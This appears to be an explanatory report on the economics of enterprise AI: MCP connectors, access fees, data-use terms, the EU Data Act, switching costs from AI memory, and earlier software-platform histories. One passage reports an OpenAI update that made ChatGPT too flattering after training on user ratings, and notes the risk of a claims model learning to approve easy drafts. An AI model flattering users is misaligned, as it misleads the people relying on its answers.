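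A vendor can also lose customers by blocking AI companies' access to its data, and some vendors have chosen to allow it. In August 2026 Salesforce announced a partnership with Anthropic that lets salespeople look up customer records by asking Claude (Capelouto, 2026, *Software and data firms rush to meet customers inside the chatbot*), even though it restricts AI companies' copying of Slack messages. Salesforce owns a stake in Anthropic, and it may also have judged that salespeople would stop opening its dashboard anyway.

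### What open connector standards change

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connectors that Anthropic published in November 2024. It works like this for the insurer:

1. The database vendor, or someone with permission to use its API, runs an MCP server, a program that stands between agents and the database.
2. The AI application connects and asks which tools the server offers. The reply might list "look up a policy" and "record a decision", with the information each one needs.
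3. The model chooses a tool and fills in the details, such as a policy number.
4. The server checks that the agent has permission, makes the request to the database and returns the result.

Connecting five AI products to eight business systems could take up to 40 separate links without a standard, but only 13 implementations with one, because each product and each system implements it once. The insurer can also connect a second AI application to the same servers, so it can change application companies more easily. A start-up whose main asset is a large set of connectors loses much of its advantage.

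MCP gives nobody a right to the data. The vendor still decides whether to offer a server, which tools to include, how many requests to accept and what to charge. If it let agents look up a policy but not record a decision, a handler would have to enter every decision by hand. Anyone else can write a server for the same database, but it still has to use the vendor's API. SAP belongs to the foundation that oversees MCP and also sells the gateway through which it wants agents to connect, so a vendor's support for an open standard is poor evidence that access will be cheap.

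### Working through the screen

An agent can avoid the API by using the same screens as the staff. The software takes a screenshot, the model chooses where to click or what to type, and the software carries out that action and takes another screenshot. This is slower than a connector, and the agent can make mistakes when the layout changes.

Working through the screen also costs more. Suppose a claim takes 20 steps and each step uses 3,000 input tokens and 150 output tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, a step costs 3 cents, so a claim costs $0.60. If wrong clicks cause another 2% of claims to need a $10 correction, that adds an average of $0.20 per claim. The total is $0.80 more per claim than with a free connector.

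That figure limits how much of the application company's $2 per claim the database vendor can take. The vendor has so far charged nothing for access.

| Situation under the current contract | Vendor receives per claim | Application company keeps per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Free connector | $0 | $2.00 |
| Paid connector, no other way in | up to $2.00 | as little as $0 |
| Paid connector, screens also possible | up to $0.80 | at least $1.20 |
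| No connector, agent uses screens | $0 | $1.20 |

If the connector is the only means of access, the vendor could ask for the entire $2. In practice it would have to accept less, because the application company also has salaries to pay and would otherwise eventually close. If the agent can also use the screens, it will do so whenever the fee exceeds $0.80, so the vendor can collect at most $0.8m a year. Refusing a connector earns the vendor nothing, so it would make sense only if the vendor had another motive, such as selling its own claims application.

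The application company bears the fee until its $3 contract with the insurer comes up for renewal. If the competing application then has to pay the same $0.80, its lowest price rises from $1 to $1.80, and the first company can raise its own price from $2 to $2.80, so the insurer pays the whole fee. The insurer would also have reason to pay much more than $2 to keep using AI, so the original ceiling disappears. Only the screens and the cost to the insurer of replacing the database then limit what the vendor can charge.

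The $0.80 should fall over time. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the cost of models of constant quality fell by 71% a year. If the model cost of working through screens fell at that rate, the total would drop to about $0.37 after one year. An insurer should therefore avoid fixing an access fee at today's level for several years.

The limit does not hold if the contract bars software from logging in as a member of staff, or if the vendor can detect and block agents. An insurer that depends on the database for every payment is unlikely to risk breaching the contract. It should settle the right to automated use before signing, while it can still choose another database.

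### Arrow's paradox and Nadella's reversal

Access fees appear on an invoice, but what a supplier learns is much harder to see. In a 1962 paper, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. Suppose a consultant offers the insurer a new method for spotting staged car accidents. The insurer can't tell what the method is worth until the consultant explains it, and by then the insurer has no need to pay. Patents help because they let an inventor disclose an idea and still stop others from using it.

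In an essay that PPC Land (2026) dates to July 12, 2026, Satya Nadella reversed the paradox by arguing that with AI, the buyer reveals the valuable information. Allen (2026) explains in *Satya Nadella's Reverse Information Paradox Could Change How Enterprises Think About AI* that a customer pays for a model and must also reveal the knowledge it needs to do useful work. By contrast, Nadella points out that the seller of Word, an older kind of software, learned nothing about the contract a customer wrote with it (quoted in poppastring, *Reverse Information Paradox by Satya Nadella*).

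The danger for the insurer is that its handlers' corrections improve a model its competitors also use. To prevent this, Nadella proposes a boundary around each company's prompts, memory, evaluations, records of agents' work and fine-tuned models.

Companies already hire consultants and lawyers who learn from one client and use the experience with the next, under contracts that protect the most sensitive facts. An AI model could spread such lessons much faster, but only if the supplier is allowed to collect them.

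In an earlier essay, *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, Nadella (2026) proposed testing control by whether a company can replace a general model without losing the expertise its system has built up. The insurer can apply this test by changing models and checking how much of its $5.50 from context remains.

Microsoft sells the kind of system Nadella recommends. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he described a shared system on which each customer could train models on its own work, and confirmed that the deepest customisation was possible only with Microsoft's own MAI models. A customer's private evaluations and work records could pass Nadella's test, because the customer could use them with another model. An MAI model trained on those records would probably fail, as would any fine-tuned model that runs only on its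 developer's service. Singh (2026), in *Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger*, considers Nadella's argument sound but notes that Microsoft would lose a lot if companies kept this knowledge outside its cloud.

### Learning for one customer and learning for all

*Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, 2023) separates two kinds of learning that Nadella's essay treats together. In within-user learning, a product improves for a customer as that customer uses it. In across-user learning, the supplier pools data from many customers, and the product improves for all of them.

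A claims application can learn within one customer, for example which garages an insurer trusts. That insurer then has more to lose by leaving, but the supplier has nothing extra to offer a new customer. The application can also learn across customers, for example by using every insurer's photographs to recognise hail damage. A supplier with more customers can then offer the next one a better product. The size of this advantage depends on how quickly extra data stops helping. If accuracy levels off after 100,000 photographs, a small competitor can soon catch up.

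Suppose ten insurers each handle 1m claims a year, and pooling their corrections reduces the share of claims that need correcting from 6% to 5%. At $10 a correction, each insurer saves an average of $0.10 a claim. A supplier whose competitors have no such data could charge up to $0.10 more per claim, or $1m a year across the ten.

Pooling can still leave one insurer worse off. Suppose this insurer's long experience of flood-prone houses saves it $0.50 a claim, or $0.5m a year, that its competitors can't save. If the shared model learns to do the same for everyone, competition on premiums will pass that saving to policyholders. The insurer should ask for at least $0.4m a year in discounts before agreeing, since it gains $0.1m from the pooled corrections, provided the supplier doesn't charge for them. It has no special advantage with hail photographs, so it could reasonably agree to pool those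 without a discount.

### What the contracts allow

In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft ruled out training general models on a customer's prompts and outputs unless the customer agreed. If a contract still contains that promise, Nadella's worst case requires the customer's consent. Terms change, so a buyer should check the version its own contract incorporates.

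The promise leaves several gaps:

- Feedback often has separate rules. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, a user who clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button sent the whole conversation, which Anthropic could keep for up to five years and use for training. A handler who clicks the button on a claim may share more than the insurer intended.
- Retention is separate from training. OpenAI and Microsoft could keep API prompts for up to 30 days to look for abuse, unless the customer arranged otherwise. Courts can also override a deletion promise. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, though the order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise.
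- Personal accounts come under consumer terms. OpenAI and Anthropic could train on consumers' conversations unless the user turned this off, so staff who paste claims into their own accounts bypass the insurer's contract.
- The application company has its own contract with the insurer. It may reserve the right to improve its product with customer data even if the model developer behind it may not.

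Developers' terms also generally prohibit customers from using a model's output to build competing models. An insurer that wants to fine-tune a small open-weight model on its claims should use its handlers' decisions as training examples, or get the developer's written confirmation that it can use the frontier model's drafts.

### Evidence that use improves a product

Suppliers rarely publish how much they gain from customers' use. Anysphere, which makes the programming editor Cursor, has published one of the clearer measurements. Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In September 2025 Anysphere reported that a model trained on those reactions made 21% fewer suggestions than the company's previous model, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Other changes to the model may account for part of the gain.

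Cursor gets feedback from programmers within seconds and handles hundreds of millions of requests a day. At a 6% error rate, the insurer's handlers would correct about 60,000 drafts a year, and a mistaken payment may come to light only months later. An application company that serves insurers would therefore learn much more slowly than Cursor.

More user feedback can make a product worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Claims handlers might approve drafts that are quick to process, and a model that learned from those approvals could become worse at spotting fraud. The insurer should use the outcomes of settled claims to judge whether the model has improved.

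### What the EU Data Act requires

Customers in the European Union have some legal rights to access their data and switch vendors, whatever their contracts say. The EU Data Act, most of which has applied since September 12, 2025, covers cloud services, including software that a vendor runs online for its customers. A vendor can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if that is technically unfeasible. It must hand over the customer's data in a usable format, and from January 12, 2027, it may not charge for switching.

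The Act also covers customers who use two services side by side, which is closer to the insurer's situation. In that case, a vendor may charge no more for transferring data out than the transfer costs it. If sending a claim's records to the application costs the database vendor $0.02, the insurer could argue that most of an $0.80 fee is unlawful. The vendor would probably reply that it is charging for an agent's actions inside its software, such as recording a decision, and that these are not data transfers. SAP's API policy allows for such duties because it exempts any data export that the law expressly requires.

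The Act's switching requirements cover cloud services, so they would not apply to an older claims database on the insurer's own servers. Vendors can also withhold their own trade secrets. The Act does not require a supplier to remove what a shared model has already learned from a customer's corrections, so the insurer has to limit that learning in the contract before its staff start using the system.

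## Estimating the switching costs that memory creates

A supplier becomes harder to leave even if it uses the insurer's corrections only to improve the insurer's own product. After two years, the claims application may hold hundreds of notes about garages and managers, and a competing application would start without them. Economists call this loss a switching cost, meaning the money, time and quality a customer loses by changing supplier.

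### How memory works

Memory is information that an AI system stores from past use and draws on in later work. Software around the model normally saves this information as text and later adds the relevant parts to the prompt, much as retrieval does with documents. The model normally does not change.

Each person has their own ChatGPT memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how this memory developed. The first version, in April 2024, was a list of facts saved mostly when the user asked, and many went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reads past conversations and condenses them. The 2026 version builds on that process and revises entries as time passes, so a trip planned for July becomes a past trip in August.

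ChatGPT retrieves only what is likely to improve an answer. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on past chats, saved facts, custom instructions, files and connected programs such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary of its memory, but the summary may omit details that ChatGPT still uses.

A company can't pool these memories. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* says that they stay with each account, can't be transferred to a colleague, and are permanently deleted if the workspace is deleted. A new claims handler therefore inherits none of the memories in their predecessor's account.

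For shared information, OpenAI offers a separate feature called company knowledge. It searches the systems that a company has connected, shows each user only what they already have permission to see, and can cite its sources (OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*). The records stay in those systems, so an insurer that left OpenAI would keep them but would have to set up its connections again.

Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 and still labels a public beta, has a memory for teams. Staff give Claude tasks by mentioning it in a Slack channel. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, each conversation runs in a temporary computing environment that Anthropic later discards, but the conversation and saved notes remain.

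Claude saves notes when someone tells it to and on its own initiative, for example when a channel reaches a decision. It can also reread transcripts of earlier work. Each channel has its own notes, as do one-to-one messages. There are also workspace notes, which Claude reads in every channel but can add to only from public channels. Anyone in a channel can ask for that channel's notes and correct them.

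| Product | Who shares the memory | What builds up | What the insurer loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business memory | One account holder | Facts and a summary of past chats | Whatever each handler fails to copy out |
| Claude Tag channel notes | Everyone in the channel | Conventions, decisions, who is responsible for what | The notes, unless someone copies them |
| Claude Tag workspace notes | Every channel in the workspace | Conventions for the whole organisation | The notes, unless someone copies them |
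| ChatGPT company knowledge | Each user, within existing permissions | Connections to other systems | The connections, but not the records |

Anthropic stores its notes and transcripts on its own servers, separate from the messages in Slack. Disconnecting the workspace deletes the notes and transcripts, and the organisation's standard data export leaves them out (Anthropic). Enterprise customers can read the transcripts through a separate compliance interface, and an administrator can open the memory files and copy the text.

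Anthropic's *Tag Claude in Slack* advertises that the longer Claude works with a team, the better it understands how the organisation thinks. If that is true, switching costs also rise the longer the team uses Claude.

### What else builds up with a supplier

According to published notes on the essay *The AI Lock-In Is Beginning!*, Jaya Gupta of Foundation Capital, who helped popularise context graphs, divides what accumulates into four kinds: code written around one model's behaviour, agents' memories, the organisational context that a vendor's product gathers through connectors, and each employee's history of working with the AI. The code forms most quickly and is easy to overlook because it sits in the customer's own programs. The employees' history takes longest to form.

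At the insurer, a program might read the payment amount from the last line of the model's draft. If a new model adds a polite sentence after the amount, the program fails even though the draft is correct. Similarly, a test suite that looks for an exact phrase will mark a correct answer wrong when another model words it differently.

Skills, which are written instructions for a recurring task, may also suit one model better than another. Fine-tuned models add to switching costs too, since they are usually tied to their developer's service. In Claude Tag, each channel also collects plugins, scheduled tasks, connections and a default model (Anthropic).

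Open standards remove only some switching costs. MCP lets a new agent reach the same database, but the newsletter *Enterprise AI Strategy* points out that such protocols don't carry over memory, workflow settings or escalation habits. Open-weight models don't eliminate switching costs either. The consultancy BCG warns that a company can come to depend on one version of such a model, the process that tuned it, or the team that runs it.

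### Discounts first, higher prices later

Paul Klemperer developed the standard theory of switching costs in the 1980s, using a two-period model. Suppose two suppliers offer the insurer equally good applications, and each pays $1 a claim for the model. The insurer will sign one three-year contract now and another when it ends. Changing supplier between contracts would cost it $0.20 per claim over the second contract.

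In the second period, the current supplier can charge up to $1.20 a claim. Above that price, the insurer would save money by moving to the rival at $1, even after the cost of switching. Both suppliers can foresee this, so each would accept a loss of up to $0.20 a claim to win the first contract, and their bidding pushes the first price down to $0.80. Ignoring interest, the insurer pays an average of $1 a claim over the six years, the same as it would with no switching cost, and neither supplier earns anything extra.

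The argument depends on competition before the first contract. The insurer in the main example pays $3 under its first contract, so it gets no discount and would still face the higher price later. A buyer can also easily underestimate the cost of leaving that memory creates, because that cost is close to zero on the day of signing. A small rival may be unable to afford an early loss, even if it has the better product.

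Farrell and Klemperer conclude in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that competition for new customers can adequately replace ordinary competition, and can even be fiercer. But they think firms probably make their products incompatible too often, and they favour policies that encourage compatibility.

Many insurers used to charge loyal customers more at renewal than new ones, until the UK regulator banned the practice for home and motor policies. A supplier that has to charge old and new customers the same price must choose between earning more from the old ones and attracting new ones. AI suppliers may therefore keep prices low while the market grows quickly and raise them when growth slows.

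### What the insurer's memory is worth to its supplier

Suppose the insurer estimates the cost of replacing its claims application. Without the old application's notes, the new one needs correcting on 15% of claims instead of 6% for the first six months. At $10 each, the 45,000 extra corrections cost $450,000.

| Cost of moving | Memory stays behind | Memory moves completely |
|---|---|---|
| Extra corrections in the first six months | $450,000 | $0 |
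| Adapting and checking instructions | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| New connections and staff training | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| Per claim over three years | $0.20 | $0.05 |

At renewal, competition from the application that saves $9 a claim limited the first company to a price of $2 a claim, assuming a free connector and a model bill of $1. It can now charge $2.20 and keep $1.20 a claim. If the insurer can export the memory, the company can charge only $2.05. The $0.15 difference saves the insurer $150,000 a year.

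The result depends on the period over which the insurer spreads the switching cost. An insurer that expects to use the new application for only one year would tolerate a premium of up to $0.60 a claim before moving. The competitor may also pay part of the switching cost, because it can hope to charge a similar premium later. Import tools are a cheap way to do this. In March 2026 Anthropic opened its memory import tool to free users to attract customers from ChatGPT and Gemini (MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026)).

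### A model of learning and price

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-period idea to model developers. In the version revised in November 2026, an established developer is the only seller in the first period. An application company (the "deployer") licenses the model and spends effort adapting it for users. In the second period, another developer offers a rival model at a low fee, and the application company decides whether to stay.

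In the first period, the established developer sets a high or a low fee and decides how much material, such as weights, documentation and tools, to publish to make its model easier to adapt. This openness encourages use, but the application company can reuse some of the published material with the rival's model.

Using a model also teaches the application company how that model behaves, which lowers the later cost of adapting it by an amount that depends on *k*. If first-period use is *U* and first-period openness is *h*, the second-period cost of adapting the established model is divided by 1 + *kU*, and the cost of adapting the rival's model is divided by 1 + *h*. In the case studied, both developers charge the low fee by the second period, so the application company stays if *kU* is at least as large as *h*. If *k* is 0.2 and *U* is 1.67, experience cuts the cost of adapting the established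 model by a quarter, and its developer keeps the customer only if *h* is no higher than 0.33.

The developer therefore has three strategies. In "Harvest" it charges the high fee, opens the model fully and lets the customer leave. In "Defend" it charges the high fee but restricts openness enough to keep the customer. In "Dominate" it charges the low fee, which encourages enough use and learning for the developer to keep the customer while being fairly open. The profits below come from the paper's formulas and its illustrative values, which include a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5.

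| Strength of learning (*k*) | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

As learning gets stronger, the developer first closes its model and then opens it again. Customers therefore can't assume that an open developer has no hold on them. The most open developer in the table has none, but the second most open has the strongest.

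If some of the experience also helps with the rival's model, the developer finds it harder to keep the customer, and "Dominate" can disappear, along with the low introductory fee. Klemperer's theory has the same implication. With exportable memory, the two bidders in the earlier example would offer $0.95 on the first contract instead of $0.80. A buyer that demands portability should therefore expect a smaller initial discount, though it is still better protected if leaving costs more than expected. Similarly, a law that forced the developer to be fully open could make it give up on keeping the customer and charge the high fee from the start, which would leave users worse off under some conditions.

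Xu and colleagues also consider a developer that owns the application company. The merged firm no longer pays a fee for the model, so it adapts the model more and learns more, but it can't use a rival model that may be cheaper to adapt. The merger raises the two firms' joint profit, users' benefit and total welfare when learning is strong enough, but can lower all three when learning is weak. Any loss is smaller if the merged firm can still use the rival model for part of its work.

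For judging a real buyer, the paper's weakest assumption is that the application company considers only its current profit when deciding how much to adapt the model, whereas a careful buyer might hold back to avoid becoming dependent. The main version of the analysis also treats the two models as equally capable, allows only two fee levels and covers a single customer. A large gap in quality, like the one between frontier models on freelance projects, could outweigh all the effects it analyses. The paper doesn't estimate *k* for any real company, so its strategies describe what could happen rather than what developers are doing.

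In the economic model, the application company's staff learn how to get good work out of one family of AI models. An export file would not contain that knowledge, so an insurer that moved all its stored notes could still face a switching cost.

### Five ways to create lock-in

Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to build switching costs deliberately, because plain model access has so few. They list five methods and state the limits of each.

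| Method | How it works | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Memory, document indexes, skills and workflows pile up around a model that is itself easy to replace | The best data sits in systems such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, and open standards may keep the software that directs agents easy to swap |
| Ecosystem | Add-ons attract more customers, and customers' data improves the product | OpenAI's GPT store was unsuccessful, Claude plugins are too thin to hold anyone, and companies hesitate to share data |
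| Commercial terms | Long contracts, committed spending and bundles make leaving expensive | Experienced buyers demand portability, regulators can easily see such terms, and only firms like Microsoft and Google can bundle AI with office software |
| Behaviour | Staff lose skills, learn one vendor's tools or grow attached to a model's style | These effects are new and poorly understood, and part of the argument is speculative |
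| Pricing by outcome | The supplier charges for results, such as a resolved complaint | Results are hard to measure, and both sides can manipulate the count |

The last method is more a way to make money from lock-in than to create it. A supplier paid per resolved complaint may close complaints without fixing them, while the customer may combine several problems into one complaint.

Commercial terms currently seem to do little to lock customers in, at least for Anthropic, since most of its large customers have no long-term contract. Lock-in seems more likely to come from embedding a product in an organisation's work. Narayanan and Kapur worry that a product like Claude Tag could become "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired", though they also expect companies to resist it more than any other product. I think they overstate how much its notes lock customers in today. Anthropic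 advises customers to keep saved instructions short and to put longer manuals in a repository that Claude can read. An administrator could probably copy a few hundred short notes in a day. The transcripts, which record how Claude handled each task, would be much harder to convert for use in a competitor's product.

### What survives a move

The import tools work by copying and pasting. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that the user pastes into the old product to get it to write out everything it has stored. The user then pastes the reply into Claude, which extracts the main points and saves them as separate entries. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. The feature is available on business plans, but it moves only one person's memory at a time. The old product may also leave things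 out of its reply, especially if it works from a condensed summary.

Google's tool can import whole chat histories as well as memories, but only into personal accounts, and not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK (Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). The insurer couldn't use it for its staff's work accounts. Large customers of OpenAI can also get memories through the compliance interface for ChatGPT Enterprise, which has long included them in its records (OpenAI). The insurer would still have to convert those records for its new supplier.

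*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) measures more directly how well instructions transfer between models. Prompts were tuned for one model on chess puzzles and then given to others. The transferred prompt raised accuracy in 31 of 49 pairings, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in two. One prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%.

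Results elsewhere are more mixed:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average change in accuracy of −1.4% when system prompts moved between models on a test of language reasoning. About 90% of individual answers stayed the same.
- In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and a few made them worse than the original prompt did.
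- *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tested prompts designed to make creative writing more varied. Prompts from a small model worked well on larger ones. In the other direction, borrowed prompts gave the small model only 64–67% of the extra variety that its own prompts did.
- For *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers cut prompts down to the shortest version that still worked on one model. Most of them also worked on the other five models, but in one setting, one model's prompt failed on all of them.

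A move therefore typically loses part of the gain from tuning, and occasionally all of it. Suppose tuned instructions had cut the insurer's error rate from 10% to 6%, and the insurer kept two thirds of that gain after a move. The new error rate would be about 7.3%, and the extra corrections would cost about $133,000 a year. If the application company retuned the instructions within three months, the loss would be about $33,000, which is small next to the $450,000 for lost memory.

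*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) is closer to the insurer's problem because it moved a whole agent between models. The agent ran on three models with the same stored state, and researchers measured how often it complied under pressure. The rate changed by 3.3 percentage points between GLM and Gemma and by 2.5 between Gemma and DeepSeek, while the 0.7-point difference between GLM and DeepSeek was within the noise. A three-point change across a million claims a year would affect 30,000 of them, so a company could notice the change of model even if it kept all its notes. But none of these experiments moved notes that a real company had built up over years, so the largest item in the insurer's estimate has the least evidence behind it.

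Moving people to a new system can be harder than moving files. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o, and Narayanan and Kapur report that OpenAI had to bring it back. Those users objected to a change of model within a single product. A claims handler has less say over which system to use than a consumer does, but staff who dislike a new system may use it less, and the insurer would lose some of its $10 saving. Attachment probably matters more in writing and advice, where buyers find it hard to judge which model does better work.

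Some companies avoid much of the switching cost by using several suppliers at once. Xu and colleagues mention that Cursor combines models from several developers with its own instructions and tools. BCG describes an entertainment company that keeps its brand rules and each creator's preferences in one internal store, from which several suppliers' models draw. A beauty company keeps its marketing knowledge the same way. BCG doesn't name these companies or say what the arrangement cost them, and it sells advice on building such systems. These examples show that the design is practical, but they are weaker evidence that most firms could switch, since most of the Azure customers with several models relied heavily on one.

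### Rehearsing a switch

A buyer can find out its own switching cost by practising the move while it still has a working supplier.

1. List everything that has built up, including notes, instructions, scheduled tasks, connections, test cases and fine-tuned models. Next to each item, write down who holds it and whether the company can get a readable copy.
2. Keep the master copy outside the supplier's product, for example as text files and database records under the insurer's control. When an agent learns that managers have waived inspections after a storm, it should write that to the insurer's store, with the date on which the waiver ends. The current product then reads the store through a connector, as any later one could.
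3. Export whatever remains in the product every few months and check a sample of the entries. Test the export well before cancelling, because leaving can delete the original.
4. Set up the strongest competitor on about 2,500 settled claims, the sample size from the earlier comparison of models. Adapt the instructions, and run it with no memory, with the supplier's export and with the insurer's own store. Neither product should have access to notes written after those claims were settled.
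5. Record the hours of work and the elapsed days, and have experienced handlers score the drafts without knowing which system wrote them.

If the insurer's current application needs correcting on 6% of claims and any quality gap lasts six months, its results might look like this.

| What the competitor receives | Claims needing correction | Cost of lost quality | Total cost of moving | Premium the supplier can charge per claim |
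|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 15% | $450,000 | $600,000 | $0.20 |
| The supplier's export | 9% | $150,000 | $300,000 | $0.10 |
| The insurer's own store | 6% | $0 | $150,000 | $0.05 |

On these figures, the insurer could justify spending up to $150,000 a year on its own store, because the store reduces the possible premium by $0.15 on each of a million claims. The insurer should check that its current product works as well with an outside store as with its built-in memory. If the drafts get worse, each extra percentage point of corrections would cost $100,000 a year, which is most of the benefit.

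The six-month figure is a guess until somebody tests it. Sending 5% of new claims to the competitor for a month would show how quickly its error rate falls as handlers correct its mistakes.

The rehearsal should also measure what the staff have learned. Following Xu and colleagues, the insurer could give the same new task to people with and without long experience of the current model and compare the hours. Suppose newcomers take 90 hours to set up a new type of claim on either model, while experienced staff take 60 on the current model and 75 on the competitor's. Newcomers then take 50% longer than experienced staff on the current model but only 20% longer on the competitor's, so about two fifths of the benefit of experience carries over. The insurer would have to pay for the rest in training and slower work, however good its export file is.

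The best time to do this is about six months before renewal, which leaves time to act on the result. An insurer that can show its supplier a tested competitor and a switching cost of $150,000 has a much better case for a price near $2.05 than one that has only a portability clause.

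## What happened to application companies on earlier software platforms

A claims application can survive its next renewal and still lose its profit over the following ten years. Application companies have depended on more powerful suppliers before, in personal computers, databases and the cloud, and enough time has passed to see who made money in those contests.

### Choosing comparable cases

It is safer to pick cases by market structure, before looking up who won, because people tend to remember the most dramatic ones. An investor who thinks of Microsoft and Lotus will expect platform owners to beat application companies, while one who thinks of SAP will expect the opposite. In a comparable market, one company sells something that another needs for its product, and the supplier could plausibly sell the finished product itself. The set should include failed platform owners as well as failed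 application companies.

The same four questions then apply to each case:

- What did the platform owner control?
- What did the application company hold that the customer would have missed?
- Who kept the margin?
- What decided the outcome?

A handful of cases can show how application companies won and lost, but estimating their odds of survival requires statistical studies of platform owners' entry into their markets.

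### The IBM PC

Personal computer makers were in the application company's position. They bought the main parts, assembled them and sold the computers to customers. Microsoft and Intel supplied the operating system and the processor, which put them in the model developer's position.

IBM entered the personal computer market in 1981 because its corporate customers had become interested in small computers. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) describes how IBM gave a group in Boca Raton, Florida, less than a year to produce a design. The group met the deadline by buying standard parts, including Intel's 8088 processor, and an operating system from Microsoft, which then had 32 employees. IBM also published technical details so that other firms could write programs and make add-ons. By 1984 the PC division's revenue exceeded $4 billion,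 which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company had it been independent.

The openness that attracted all those programs also helped IBM's competitors. Their copies of the PC, called clones, ran the same software, and from 1986 the clone makers led IBM in hardware design. IBM then tried to move the industry to a new, partly proprietary design, but buyers didn't follow. InformationWeek's *IBM Reveals PC Operation Was Unprofitable For Three Years* reports losses of $397 million in 2001, $171 million in 2002, $258 million in 2003, and $139 million on sales of $5.2 billion in the first half of 2004. IBM sold most of the business to the Chinese company Lenovo for $1.75 billion, according to the Associated Press's *IBM's PC Business Has Been Losing Money* (2004).

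Bresnahan and colleagues blame IBM's decline in the PC market on a conflict inside the company. The PC division took risks, as its market required, and its failures damaged a reputation for reliability that IBM also needed to sell mainframes. IBM's own sales force also competed with the retailers that sold the PC. By early 1985, IBM had ended the division's independence. The usual explanation is that IBM foolishly bought the PC's most important parts from outsiders, but Bresnahan and colleagues argue that IBM had only a short time to set a standard for office computers and that its normal process would have taken too long.

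That explains why IBM lost its lead over other computer makers, but not why computer makers as a group earned so little. In *Who profits from innovation in global value chains*, Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden traced the companies behind one 2005 Hewlett-Packard (HP) notebook. These are their operating margins, the share of revenue left after direct costs, research, sales and administration.

| Role in the HP notebook | Company | Operating margin, 2005 |
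|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Microsoft | 36.6% |
| Processor | Intel | 31.1% |
| Computer maker | HP | 4.0% |
| Assembly | Average of HP's four contractors | 2.4% |

Customers who switched from HP to another PC maker kept all their programs and files, but leaving Windows or Intel-compatible processors would have meant replacing much of that software. They therefore depended more on Microsoft and Intel than on HP, although HP's name was on the machine.

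The margins cover whole companies, and HP also sold printers and servers. For the notebook alone, *Who profits from Innovation in Global Value Chains* (Dedrick and Kraemer, 2012) puts HP's gross margin at 28% of the $1,189 wholesale price, or $333, against about $214 for Microsoft and Intel together. HP had the largest gross profit on the machine but spent most of it on selling, supporting and developing its products. An application company could spend most of a $2 gross profit per claim in the same way. At HP's operating margin, it would keep $0.12 of its $3 a claim, while a model developer with Microsoft's margin would keep $0.37 of its $1.

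Apple did better than HP with a similar set of suppliers. It wrote the iPod's software itself, and its operating margin in 2005 was 11.8%, although it spent about the same share of revenue on research as HP. A supplier's high margin may not last, however, if one customer can replace its product at the next revision. PortalPlayer made the iPod's main chip and had an operating margin of 20.4% that year, but 93% of its sales depended on Apple. In 2006 Apple began designing iPods without PortalPlayer's chips, and PortalPlayer soon ran into trouble and sold itself to Nvidia.

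### Lotus 1-2-3 and WordPerfect

Lotus released its spreadsheet, 1-2-3, for the IBM PC in January 1983 and sold about $53 million of it that year. By the late 1980s it had roughly 70% of the PC spreadsheet market. WordPerfect became the leading PC word processor. Both programs ran on DOS, Microsoft's text-based operating system. Each company's main assets were its users' habits, files and macros (small programs that automate repeated steps).

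Microsoft released Excel for Windows in 1987 and Word for Windows in 1989, but Windows became popular only with version 3.0 in 1990. Lotus and WordPerfect had put much of their effort into OS/2, which IBM and Microsoft had jointly promoted as the successor to DOS, and neither released a Windows version until the second half of 1991. By then Microsoft was selling Word, Excel and PowerPoint together as Office, for much less than the separate programs cost. Microsoft also made switching easier by letting Excel open Lotus 1-2-3 files and by including help in both Excel and Word for people who knew the rival program's commands.

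Novell bought WordPerfect in 1994. In its later lawsuit against Microsoft, Novell said that WordPerfect's market share fell from almost 50% in 1990 to less than 10% in 1996, and that the value of Novell's office programs fell from $1.2 billion to $170 million in about two years. IBM bought Lotus for $3.5 billion in 1995, mainly to get Notes, Lotus's program for email and shared documents.

Novell sued Microsoft over a set of Windows 95 interfaces that WordPerfect's programmers had been using. Microsoft withdrew support for them in October 1994, before Windows 95 went on sale, and Novell said this delayed its product. The jury could not agree on a verdict in 2011, and in 2013 a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft, reasoning that even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its competitors. A company that builds on someone else's interface can therefore lose it and have no legal remedy.

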